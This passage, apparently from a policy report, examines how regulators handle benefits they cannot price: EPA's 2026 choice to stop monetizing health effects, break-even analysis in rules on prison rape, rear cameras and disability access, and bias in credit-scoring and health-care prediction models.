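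For the final rule, EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) described the health effects only in words. The agency said that its earlier practice of putting a dollar value on them had given the public "a false sense of precision". For instance, when detailed modelling was impractical, it had multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. The agency argued that the remaining benefits become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, and questioned whether to count improvements in places that already meet national standards. It also objected that most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants had come from reducing particles and ozone. It would keep reporting emissions in tons until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to put a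 dollar value on them again.

The agency is right that the figures were uncertain. The 2024 analysis used values per ton calculated for industrial boilers because nobody had calculated any for turbines. It also described a test in which the per-ton method came within 30% of detailed modelling for particles in four scenarios and within 60% in a fifth. The method was less accurate for nitrogen oxides, but still within a factor of two. The choice of health studies made a bigger difference, changing the estimated benefit by a factor of more than three.

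None of this justifies the agency giving no figure. Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, using methods that outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, adds that officials learn more from a wide range, such as $500 million to $1 billion, than from a blank, which suggests that the benefit is zero. Reporting tons of emissions instead helps little, because it does not show who breathes the pollution or how ill it makes them. Robinson also doubts that the change is temporary, since deep cuts to the EPA's staff and budget make better methods unlikely soon.

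On places that already meet the national standards, Resources for the Future replies that a standard is a policy choice about acceptable risk. Expert reviews have generally supported a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe level. A benefit also counts when it is a side effect. Congress limited highway speeds to 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, but the limit also saved lives, and an analysis that ignored those lives would have been wrong about what the law did.

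The strongest objection is that the EPA did not apply its new caution about benefits to costs. Resources for the Future counts six lines on the uncertainty of the cost estimates. The EPA also estimated how much fuel some of the new turbines would save over 30 years using a single price for natural gas, although nobody knows what gas will cost in 2050 either. If an optimizer drops uncertain benefits but keeps uncertain savings, its errors will tend to favour the firms it regulates over the people who breathe the air.

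### What the blank hid

The final turbine rule was far weaker than the proposal, according to Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026). The EPA expected the final rule to save turbine operators a net $4.8 million to $12.4 million a year and to cut nitrogen oxides by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. The proposal would have cut them by 2,659 tons, though the two analyses also used different data on the controls that new turbines already have.

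The EPA's 2024 values allow a rough estimate of the missing figure. They imply that avoiding a ton of nitrogen oxides in 2032 is worth about $25,000 or $86,500, and that an extra ton of ammonia does about $111,000 or $229,000 of harm. The EPA projected 54 extra tons of ammonia that year, which it considered probably too high. On these numbers, the final rule's effect on health in 2032 is between a loss of about $11 million and a gain of about $13 million. Compared with having no new rule, the people affected may therefore have lost very little because the figure was missing. Any larger loss came from the EPA's choice of the weaker version of the rule.

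The same practice could hide much larger benefits in other rules. Robinson reports that the EPA's central estimates for the 2024 soot standard were $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits in 2032. Without a dollar value for cleaner air, an analysis of the standard would show little except the $590 million in costs.

The turbine rule took effect on March 16, 2026, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which corrects some of the rule's technical errors. Resources for the Future expects the agency to also leave health benefits out of many upcoming deregulatory actions.

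An earlier study by Resources for the Future shows how this could change a decision. It examined rules that the first Trump administration was considering for repeal, including the EPA's 2016 limits on emissions from oil and gas production. Counting only the savings to industry favoured repeal, but counting the lost benefits as well showed that repeal would leave society worse off. This is close to the test for neglect, because it compares the choices an optimizer would make with and without one group's figures. However, it shows what an official who followed the total would do, and real officials may have acted differently.

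A figure can also matter outside the formal analysis. When the EPA announced the 2024 soot standard, it said in the first paragraph of its press release that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths. Joe Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law that such estimates had helped the public understand the value of the agency's work (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*). Even when the law forbids officials to weigh costs against benefits, people whose interests haven't been quantified may find it harder to win public support.

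### Who decides that something cannot be counted?

In the wetlands case, the Trump administration had made clear that it disliked the rule before the EPA reclassified most of the rule's estimated benefits as unquantifiable, which cut the estimate by 85% to 90%. Sinden's sources show that President Trump had ordered a review of the rule by early March 2017, and that the new analysis was in the news by July.

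The 2026 change is less clearly tailored to one result. It covers fine particles and ozone in general, so it also removes figures that would help the administration defend rules it wants to keep. But an administration that mostly loosens air rules will gain from the change more often than it loses. In both cases, the agency had recently produced the figures it then declined to give, so the people affected became hard to model because of the agency's own decision.

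Regulators who want to issue a rule can also be tempted to leave its benefits unquantified if the measurable ones look small. The people whose benefits go uncounted then win, but they lose when the same omission hides the cost of a repeal. Readers of the analysis learn equally little about them in both cases. Leaving out the estimates gives officials more freedom, so what happens to these people depends heavily on what the officials want.

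Some figures are missing because the evidence is too weak to support them. The evidence linking mercury to heart disease was weaker than the evidence on IQ, and the EPA could not have produced a precise figure even if it had wanted to. One way to tell whether an agency left out a figure for this reason is to check whether it applies the same standard of proof to costs, and whether it kept to that standard before it knew which result it wanted.

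### Why the effect of a missing number is hard to isolate

To test whether a missing figure changes decisions, a researcher would need to compare similar rules that differ only in whether the agency supplied that figure. Neither Masur and Posner's data nor Sinden's allow this comparison. Agencies may analyse expensive rules more thoroughly, statutes force some decisions regardless of the figures, and few records remain of proposals that officials abandon early. Above all, the same officials often choose both the rule and what to count.

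The EPA's 2026 change would be hard to use as a natural experiment, because the administration was also loosening air rules for other reasons. The change removed figures for two pollutants on a known date, so a researcher could compare later rules on those pollutants with rules on others whose benefits the agency still prices. But weaker rules on the two pollutants would not show that the missing figures were the cause.

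A controlled experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could give experienced officials the same impact analysis and ask which version of the rule they would issue. Half of the copies would give a dollar value for the health benefits, and the rest would only describe them. If the officials who saw only a description chose weaker rules, the missing number would be the likely reason. The result would apply to decisions made on paper, without lobbyists, lawsuits or instructions from a president.

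## How does break-even analysis work, and does it protect what cannot be counted?

An official who has a cost in dollars and a benefit only in words can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The calculation starts with a subtraction:

required benefit = cost − monetized benefit.

Suppose a rule to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users costs $500 million and has monetized benefits of $450 million. For the rule to break even, its other benefits, such as dignity and independence, must be worth at least the $50 million shortfall. Few people can tell whether that is a lot, so the agency can divide it by the number of people helped. If the rule helps 100,000 people, the required benefit is $500 each. If an agency knows the value of preventing one event but not how many events a rule will prevent, it can divide the shortfall by that value to find how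 many the rule must prevent. For a rule against a rare disaster, it can divide the shortfall by the size of the loss to find how much the rule must reduce the disaster's probability.

Break-even analysis never treats an unquantified benefit as zero. When the benefit to a group of people has no figure, a convincing case that it exceeds the break-even threshold can replace a precise estimate.

### Judging whether a benefit is large enough

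Sunstein suggests three aids to that judgment. The most useful is a floor or a ceiling on the benefit. A property company may not know what its new flats will rent for, but if it needs $800 a month for each and worse flats nearby rent for $900, it can go ahead. An agency can likewise go ahead if it can defend a lowest plausible benefit above the threshold, or decline if it can defend a highest plausible benefit below it.

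If it has no such bound, it can compare the threshold with values that agencies have set. In 2014 they valued preventing one death at about $9 million, because people would pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. The EPA valued a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. If a rule targets an illness milder than a heart attack but would break even only at $1 million a case, officials should be suspicious of it.

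When neither aid is available, the agency can at least state when the rule would be worthwhile. Sunstein calls this a conditional justification and imagines a $200 million rule whose only benefits are cleaner lakes and rivers. If the rule would slightly improve 20 small lakes, it costs $10 million per lake and is hard to defend. If it would greatly improve 200,000 bodies of water, it costs $1,000 for each and is probably a good idea. The agency should therefore start by counting the bodies of water that the rule would improve.

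### How many assaults must a rule prevent?

The 2012 prison rule would cost $468.5 million a year. The Department of Justice could not predict how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it had two values for preventing the rape of an adult prisoner: about $310,000, from a survey of what citizens would pay to prevent a rape, and about $480,000, from the compensation victims receive through the legal system. Dividing the cost by these values gives break-even thresholds of about 1,511 and 976 prevented rapes a year. The department's own threshold was 1,671, which implies a value of about $280,000 per rape prevented. All three thresholds are below 1% of Sunstein's annual total of 260,000 cases.

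A low break-even point of one per cent is not evidence that the rule works, because the new monitoring and training might not prevent any assaults. Sunstein faults the department for not explaining why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 assaults.

The dollar values are uncertain too. The survey asked about rape in general, and it asked citizens what they would pay to protect other people, whereas agencies normally ask what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves. That method would have worked badly here, because prisoners have little money and could offer only small sums however much they feared an assault. Sunstein therefore prefers the compensation figure. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) is sceptical of both figures, which imply that someone would take a job with an extra 1 in 100 chance each year of being forcibly raped for about $4,000 more pay.

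If that seems far too low, the rule becomes easier to justify, because at $1 million a case it would need to prevent only 469 rapes. Break-even analysis can work even with a very poor estimate when any likely error is in the same direction. Here, the estimate that most needed defending was the number of assaults prevented.

### The price of easier parking

When the Department of Transportation proposed its rear-view camera rule in 2010, it calculated that the cameras would be worth their cost if the unpriced benefits came to $65 to $79 per vehicle. It gave no such calculation with the final rule in 2014, although counted costs still exceeded counted benefits by $161 million to $315 million, depending on the equipment and the discount rate.

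Sunstein tried to supply one in a 2014 draft of *The Limits of Quantification*. The draft values easier driving and parking at $30 a car, multiplies this by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, which would nearly close a gap of about $200 million. The correct product is $1.8 million. *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis* (Sunstein 2019) instead multiplies $20 by eight million cars, which correctly gives $160 million.

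Eight million cars is probably too many, because the department expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. If Americans buy 17 million vehicles a year, as Sunstein assumes elsewhere in the paper, the rule would add cameras to about 4.6 million of them. At $20 per car, that comes to only $92 million. The department's main estimate of the gap, at a 3% discount rate, is $202 million, so the unpriced benefits would have to be worth about $44 per car to close it.

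The rule can still pass, because Sunstein counts only one year of what he describes as a $20 annual benefit, while the department's figures cover the whole life of each vehicle. A driver who gains $20 a year gains more than $44 within three years.

Sunstein's 2019 online survey of 403 Americans also suggests that $44 is a modest figure. About 56% said they would want at least $300 to buy a car without a camera. Fewer than 6% would accept $50 or less, almost none of whom owned a car with a camera. The $300 should not simply be added to the department's total, because it presumably includes some of the safety benefit the department had already counted, and people may ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the survey shows that a short questionnaire could estimate a benefit the department had called "not yet quantifiable."

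Protecting children from being run over adds less to the total. The department valued each death avoided at the standard $9 million. Sunstein cites research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, which would add $45 million to the benefits. A value of $27 million would add $90 million. Neither increase alone would raise the benefits to the level of the costs, and nobody has put a dollar value on the anguish of a parent who kills their own child. On these numbers, the rule passes mainly because drivers like seeing behind them when they park. The children benefit from the same equipment, much as the village in the river example benefits when the regulator cleans the water for the town.

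### A rule against a rare disaster

Suppose a financial regulation costs $5 billion a year and a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion. The regulation breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points, because $5 billion is 0.5% of $1 trillion.

Whether that is plausible depends on how likely a crisis is without the rule. If the chance is 2% a year, the rule must lower it to 1.5%, which means preventing a quarter of all crises. If the chance is 0.4%, even a rule that prevented every crisis would not break even, because it would lower the chance by 0.4 percentage points and the rule needs 0.5. An agency may therefore be able to reject a rule with some confidence, although it could never show that the rule works. A country should expect two crises in a century at 2% a year and one and a half at 1.5%, and no regulator will collect enough data to tell these rates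 apart.

Officials can also skip the break-even calculation. In another of Sunstein's stylized cases, an agency wants airport scanners that cost $900 million and points out that a single terrorist attack could cost far more. The same is true of almost any precaution against terrorism. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the scanners must cut its probability by at least 0.9 percentage points to break even, and the agency needs a reason to think they will.

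### Five cents a visit

The same cost can look trivial or enormous depending on the unit. In its 2010 analysis of a rule on access for disabled people, the Department of Justice found that for one type of single-user toilet room, costs exceeded monetized benefits by about $32.6 million a year. It expected disabled people to use the improved rooms 677 million times a year. For these rooms, the rule would therefore break even if disabled people valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Rooms whose doors open inwards cost more to alter and get far fewer visits, so their threshold was about $2.20 a visit.

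Sunstein warns that such small units can mislead. Someone who uses a workplace bathroom twice a day for 300 days a year makes 600 visits, so a threshold of $2 a visit is $1,200 a year. The department also divided the cost among all Americans and found that each requirement would break even if each American valued it at between 2 and 7 cents a year. An opponent of the rule could just as accurately cite the total of $32.6 million. A yearly amount per person helped would be a better way to read the threshold. For the rooms at 5 cents a visit, it would be about $30 for the same worker.

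### What the guidance requires and what agencies do

The White House budget office issued Circular A-4, its guidance on impact analyses, in 2003, and the Biden administration substantially updated it in 2023. President Trump has since revoked the order that began the update, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and in January 2025 he told the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. Agencies must follow that version unless the office has since replaced it.

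The circular tells officials to do a break-even analysis, which it also calls a threshold analysis, if the unquantified effects are likely to be important. They should say which of these effects matter most and why they could not quantify them. If an unquantified effect influences the choice of policy, they should explain how and describe its likelihood, timing and distribution. The circular also warns that the option with the largest counted net benefit is not necessarily the most efficient one, and it tells officials to use "professional judgment" to decide how much weight the uncounted effects deserve. Farber points out that the circular treats break-even analysis as one source of help among several, whereas Sunstein comes close to making break-even analysis the deciding test.

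Agencies use the method widely, according to Farber, but they can still leave it out when it would matter most. Sunstein was disappointed that the final camera rule had no formal break-even analysis and suspects that the department thought the assumptions would be too speculative.

The Food and Drug Administration included a break-even analysis in 2015, when it required food companies to identify hazards and take steps to prevent them. Outbreaks of food poisoning are sporadic and depend on complicated supply chains, so the agency could not predict how many the rule would prevent. Instead, it calculated how effective the rule would have to be to break even. The Regulatory Review calls this a success because the method suited the problem. A stronger test would be whether illness later fell by as much as the rule needed to break even.

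### Is the answer only a hunch?

If an agency has no floor, no ceiling and no useful comparison, it cannot decide from the threshold alone. A critic might say it could just as well toss a coin. Sunstein accepts that this objection has considerable force, and that an agency that goes ahead anyway is following a hunch or prefers to be cautious. The reply is that some decisions really are hard, and break-even analysis at least shows why. It identifies the missing fact, lets outsiders see what the agency is assuming, and gives later researchers something to check.

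The camera rule shows how much can depend on the hunch. Sunstein recalls that when officials first brought their options to the White House in 2009, they estimated that cameras would cost about $15 million per life saved, well above the standard value. Over the objections of some staff, he signalled that the White House would probably be receptive to cameras, partly because he believed the unquantified benefits would justify the cost. The break-even arithmetic that supports this belief came later.

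Farber doubts that officials can set reliable bounds on a quantity they cannot estimate. They may agree with one another too readily or give too little weight to distant losses. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists might fly jets into buildings or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Leaving out the unlikely end of a range is especially dangerous when that end contains most of the harm. Suppose a rule costs $300 million, and the harm it would prevent is probably $100 million but has a 5% chance of being $10 billion. The most likely benefit is far below the $300 million needed to break even, but the average benefit is $595 million, so the rule is worth having.

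Comparisons with established values can also mislead. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. Farber answers that a slightly cleaner bay could easily be worth more than $9 million to the people who fish in it. That figure, the official value of a life, reflects the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs, so it is a poor guide to what a fishery, a rare whale or equal access to a building is worth. The comparison also depends on how the benefit is framed. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons of pollution a day, and people would pay about 25 cents, the price of one cigarette, to stop each gallon, then stopping it all is worth about $11 million a year, more than the official value of a life.

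No one has shown that officials make better decisions with break-even analysis than without it. Farber notes that Sunstein cites no experiment comparing it with other methods, and no study that later checked whether benefits exceeded the threshold. Sunstein replies convincingly that the method makes decisions more open, since a reader can dispute the assumption that $44 is a reasonable value for easier driving but can't dispute a statement that the benefits are "significant". The method offers less to people whose benefits are uncounted, because when the threshold is neither obviously low nor obviously high, the outcome still depends on what the officials already wanted.

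### Passing is not the same as being best

A rule that clearly passes a break-even test may still do too little. When the Department of Justice proposed its prison standards, several commenters asked for stricter ones because the proposal passed so easily. The department refused, arguing in part that some states might not fully carry out more expensive standards. Farber finds this a poor reason, since states that don't carry out a standard don't pay for it either. He thinks break-even analysis makes such refusals easier because it compares the proposal only with doing nothing. Under the test for neglect, prisoners whom a stricter rule would have protected can have a shortfall even though the rule passed.

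Agencies can reduce this problem by applying the test to each additional step. Suppose stricter prison standards would cost another $100 million a year. If preventing a rape is valued at $310,000, the stricter standards would have to prevent another 323 rapes a year to break even, however many the original standards prevent.

The same approach can show that a rule goes too far. In 2010 the Department of Transportation estimated that putting cameras only in light trucks would have a net cost of $237 million to $435 million. Putting them in passenger cars as well raised this to $727 million to $1,084 million. To justify including cars, the unpriced benefits of cameras in cars therefore had to be worth roughly $490 million to $650 million. A single threshold for the whole rule hides this, because large unpriced benefits from trucks could make up for small ones from cars.

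### Keeping the missing benefit in view

An agency can add a letter to its total to represent unpriced benefits. The camera rule's benefits would then be "$265 million + B". This stops readers from mistaking $265 million for the full benefit, but it doesn't show how large B is. Break-even analysis adds that B must be at least $281 million for the rule's benefits to cover its cost of $546 million.

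Star ratings go a little further by separating major effects from minor ones. An agency might give three stars to preventing children's deaths and one star to easier parking. But stars can't be converted into dollars, so officials still have to decide whether three stars outweigh a gap of $281 million. An agency that wants a rule can also award stars generously, just as it can call a benefit "substantial".

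The law professor Arden Rowell would exclude hard-to-price effects from the cost-benefit total but still have officials consider them when they decide. This avoids inventing a price for dignity. It depends on officials looking at more than the total, so it would not help anyone whose case is decided by a procedure that uses only the total.

Written descriptions can carry some legal force. Farber describes a case in which a federal appeals court overturned the approval of new railway lines to coal mines, partly because the agency had not discussed the air pollution from the extra coal that power stations would burn. The court said that an agency must discuss an effect whose nature is foreseeable, even if its extent is not. The agency therefore had to include the people breathing that air in its analysis, but it did not have to give them any particular weight in its decision.

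### Putting a number on it anyway

Multi-criteria scoring gives every effect a score and a weight, including effects with no price. Suppose officials score several safety devices from 0 to 100 on cost, general safety and protection of children, with weights of 50, 30 and 20. If the cheapest and most expensive devices differ by $600 million, the officials have implicitly valued a full 100 points on protecting children at 20/50 of that difference, or $240 million.

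That implied price can change for no good reason. If someone adds a device expensive enough to double the cost range to $1.2 billion, and the weights stay the same, the implied price of protecting children rises to $480 million. Unlike a simple sum of priced effects, the method guarantees that children have a score, but officials should work out the implied prices before they trust the ranking.

Surveys are another way to get a price. Farber argues that when officials compare a sea otter with a human life by intuition, they are in effect running a survey with a tiny and unrepresentative sample, so it might be better to survey the public properly. Sunstein objects that people often offer to pay the same amount whatever the size of the environmental problem, which suggests that they are paying to feel good. Some economists think careful survey design can fix much of this problem. For uncertain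 risks, agencies could survey a wide range of experts instead of relying on their own staff.

When experts can give a range but no odds, Farber points to decision rules that combine the best and worst cases. Suppose a regulation costing $300 million would prevent harm of somewhere between $50 million and $1 billion. The official chooses how much weight to put on the worst case ($1 billion) and puts the rest on the best case ($50 million). The regulation passes if the worst case gets more than about 26% of the weight. A break-even analysis would show only that the $300 million threshold lies inside the range, whereas this approach requires the official to state how cautious to be.

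Masur and Posner's plan for published guesses is the most demanding, because agencies would also have to plan how to test each guess after the rule takes effect and keep their estimates consistent with one another's. They describe this as loosely Bayesian. Suppose the Department of Justice guesses that its prison rule will prevent 1,000 rapes a year, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A later study puts the number at 3,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Because the study's standard deviation is half as large, the study gets four times the weight, and the revised estimate is 2,600.

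At $310,000 a case, the threshold is 1,511 cases, so the rule fails on the first guess and easily passes on the revised one. But a department that acted on its first guess would not have issued the rule, leaving nothing to study. Guesses that are too low are therefore less likely to be corrected than guesses that are too high. The newcomers in the home-care example had the same problem when the city learned mainly about the people it helped.

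One solution would be a trial in a few prisons, which would work like an exploration bonus. Masur and Posner also cite a proposal by the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee for rules that expire on a set date, so an agency can act under uncertainty and decide again once it has evidence.

### Standards that do not need the number

Congress can remove the need to price a benefit by choosing a different test. Sinden favours standards based on what is technically feasible or what health requires, because agencies can set them with the information they have. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, existing large sources of hazardous air pollutants must match the best-performing 12% of their industry, and new ones must match the best-controlled source already operating. To set such a standard, the EPA has to know how clean the best plants are, but not how many cancers benzene causes or what preventing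 each one is worth. The protection for people near the plants therefore doesn't depend on whether the harm to them can be counted.

Farber suggests using a statute's stated priorities as a tiebreaker when the balance of costs and benefits is unclear. The Prison Rape Elimination Act calls for zero tolerance and makes prevention a top priority in every prison system, although Congress also wanted to limit the cost. An official unsure whether the rule would prevent 1,511 rapes could then decide in the prisoners' favour.

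These standards have flaws too. A feasibility standard can require expensive equipment where hardly anyone lives, or fail to require a cheap improvement because no plant has tried it yet. If a whole industry pollutes heavily, matching its cleanest plants may still leave the neighbours breathing dangerous air. A health-based standard protects them better when there is a safe level of exposure. For pollutants such as fine particles, where researchers have found no such level, someone still has to decide how much harm to accept.

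## Do prediction systems in use favour people who are easy to predict?

Lenders, hospitals and employment offices use statistical predictions to decide whom to serve, and they can predict outcomes much better for some people than for others. In the home-care example, people with noisy measurements lost out when places were scarce and the city shrank its estimates correctly. US mortgage lending shows a similar pattern for minority applicants. But real systems have other faults, and some of these faults help people who are hard to predict.

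### Credit scores are less accurate for some borrowers

A credit score estimates, from someone's borrowing record, how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used US score, VantageScore 3.0, worked for people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. Lenders turned many of these people down, so nobody could see whether they would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson instead checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying.

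The main measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who kept up with payments had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The figure was 0.863 for white applicants and 0.805 for racial and ethnic minorities. It was 0.787 for the poorest quarter of applicants and 0.868 for everyone else.

One possible cause of the gap in accuracy is that everyone is scored with the same formula, which developers fit to data in which minorities are outnumbered. US law forbids the use of race in credit scoring, so developers can't use a separate formula for each group. Blattner and Nelson tested this explanation by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. They trained a separate model for each group, then a single model in which both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed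 the gap much, whether they used a traditional statistical model or machine learning.

The other possible cause is the records themselves. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people who had held only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people who had held 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have held only one or two. People with a past default were also harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by the length and variety of their records and whether they included defaults. Differences between groups in their mix of file types accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

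Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that these borrowers have less stable incomes, so that even a thorough and accurate record of their past would be little help in predicting whether they will miss a payment next year. If so, about half of the problem is poor measurement, which better records could fix, and much of the rest exists because the outcome is hard to predict from any record.

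### What more accurate scores would change

To measure the harm done by the noise, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often borrowers who were only just approved defaulted. US regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used these extra loans to estimate the default rate. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the borrowers who were only just approved have a default rate of 30%. The more this rate exceeds the average for all borrowers, the more it suggests the lender knows about its applicants.

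They estimated from this and other data that the noise in minority applicants' scores has 2.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in other applicants' scores. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from applicants whom lenders now reject but would accept if they knew the true risk, and these applicants have a shortfall by the test for neglect.

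Low-income applicants would gain much less from equal precision. Their approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also spot more of the bad risks they now approve by mistake. The estimate for this group is also less reliable, since the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to it. The paper's summary, that equal precision would cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, is therefore fair for minority approvals but not for low-income ones. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* cites the 2024 version, which is still a working paper.

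Minority applicants would probably do worse if lenders looked only at credit scores. When Blattner and Nelson removed all other information from their model, such as the size of the deposit and what a loan officer had learned about the applicant, the gap in wrongful rejections grew. None of this means that minority applicants would do better without scores.

### When an inaccurate score is too generous

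A newer study with better data on race, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), found that credit scores overrate disadvantaged borrowers as a group. It linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. At the same score, people who grew up in poor families also fell behind more often than those from rich ones.

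Noise alone can produce this pattern, because the best estimate of someone's true score lies between their measured score and their group's average. Suppose true scores average 620 in one group and 720 in another, and half of the variation in measured scores within each group is noise. Among people with a measured score of 650, the true score averages 635 in the first group and 685 in the second. A lender that treats everyone with a 650 alike is too generous to the first group, even though noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show the same effect.

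Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score used race to predict repayment, the gap between Black and white borrowers would grow from 100 points to about 130. US law prevents this, so many Black borrowers benefit from being hard to tell apart from other borrowers. The benefit does not go to those with the strongest complaint, who will pay every bill but have too low a score. Bakker and colleagues also found that Black borrowers had started with lower scores than others with the same later repayment record. An individual's score can therefore be too low even when the group's average score is too high.

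Thin files also seem to matter less in the general population than among mortgage applicants. By age 30, 94% of Black Americans have a credit file, compared with 91% nationally, and they have about 10 accounts each, compared with 11 for white Americans. Most of the gap in average scores comes from late payments, often on phone and utility bills. These findings are consistent with Blattner and Nelson, who were explaining why scores are less accurate for some groups, not why they are lower. But they suggest that even perfectly accurate scores would be very unequal.

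Poor data on race can easily hide a difference in overrating. VantageScore's own check in 2022 found no such difference, but it used the racial make-up of postal districts in place of each borrower's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it was mainly due to the postal data.

### Adding rent and bank accounts

Since 2021, researchers have tested several ways of filling the gaps in people's credit files. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) compared models with and without bank account data, which show income, savings and regular expenses. Adding these data made predictions more accurate for every subgroup, but switching to machine learning helped more, improving accuracy by up to 2% and increasing approvals by up to 4%. The study had too little data on people with little or no credit history, who might gain the most. JPMorgan Chase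 and Capital One supported the work.

The evidence is more encouraging for small firms. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) analysed about 38,000 loans from two online lenders and found that bank-account data was particularly useful for judging young businesses. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that a machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used consumer score, which misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores. This finding is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's result, because a better model can help everyone and still leave one group harder to predict than another.

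Rent is an obvious thing to add to credit records because it is many people's largest regular payment. According to the Kansas City Fed, landlords have rarely reported it, and until recently the two main US credit scores left it out even when they did. VantageScore (2025) analysed more than 600,000 renters and identified 11% more defaults with its newest score when it included records of rent paid on time. It estimates that only 13% of renters have such records on file. The company sells the score, so it has an interest in this result, but a randomized trial also supports rent reporting. NLIHC, a US housing coalition, says that reporting helped tenants with low scores or none to reach scores above 601, where lenders stop treating borrowers as the riskiest class.

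More data can also hurt the people it describes. NCLC's *Even the Catch 22s Come with Catch 22s* (2022) points out that full reporting would include missed rent as well as rent paid on time. In September 2020, about one in four Black renters and one in nine white renters had fallen behind. A missed payment could stay on their files for up to seven years and make it harder to rent another home. Reporting only on-time payments avoids this but gives lenders a less accurate picture.

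### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used program that ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

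The program predicted costs, as its designers had asked, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients had less access to care, so the same illness led to lower spending. Suppose two people are equally ill and each needs ten appointments a year, but one gets ten and the other gets seven. If the difference were only noise, averaging many years of bills would bring their costs closer together. Here, averaging would only give a more precise estimate that the second patient costs 30% less. The program's objective doesn't count the appointments that this patient needed but did not get.

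Extra information can even make such a program worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, derive how the average squared error in predicting true need changes when a model trained on a proxy gets a new piece of information:

change in error = S − 2T.

Among people the model previously could not distinguish, S is the variance that the new information adds to the model's predictions, and T is the covariance between those predictions and true need. If the proxy is true need plus independent noise, T equals S, so the error always falls. With a biased proxy, T can be smaller than S. If S is 0.2 and T is 0.15, the error falls by 0.1. If T is only 0.05, the error rises by 0.1, even though predictions still tend to rise slightly with true need.

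Their main example is policing. Suppose two people have been arrested equally often, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of future arrests but worsen its predictions of future crime. Distance from a clinic could have the same effect in health care. If two patients have equal past bills, the one who lives farther away is probably sicker, because distance discourages visits for milder illness, but may well have lower bills next year.

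The health program was fairly easy to improve because evidence on patients' needs was already available, and the designers only had to make the program predict something closer to those needs. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. When the program predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions, the bias fell by 86% on one measure.

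Others have since tried to catch the mistake earlier. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes how Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review algorithms that take account of race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells developers to ask whether their prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for comparing possible targets and finds that it can identify the least biased one using the records of about 1,000 patients. All of these methods require a direct measure of health to compare with the proxy.

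*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues' main findings come from one program at one academic hospital. The findings also don't show that Black patients would have received more help if doctors had chosen patients without software. Human decisions produced the unequal spending, so doctors might have repeated the pattern. But a doctor can notice that a patient's diabetes is out of control, regardless of the patient's bills.

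### Finding the jobseekers who need help most

Public services often have a choice between predicting people's needs better and simply helping more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. They judge a programme by the share of the worst-off people it reaches, and calculate

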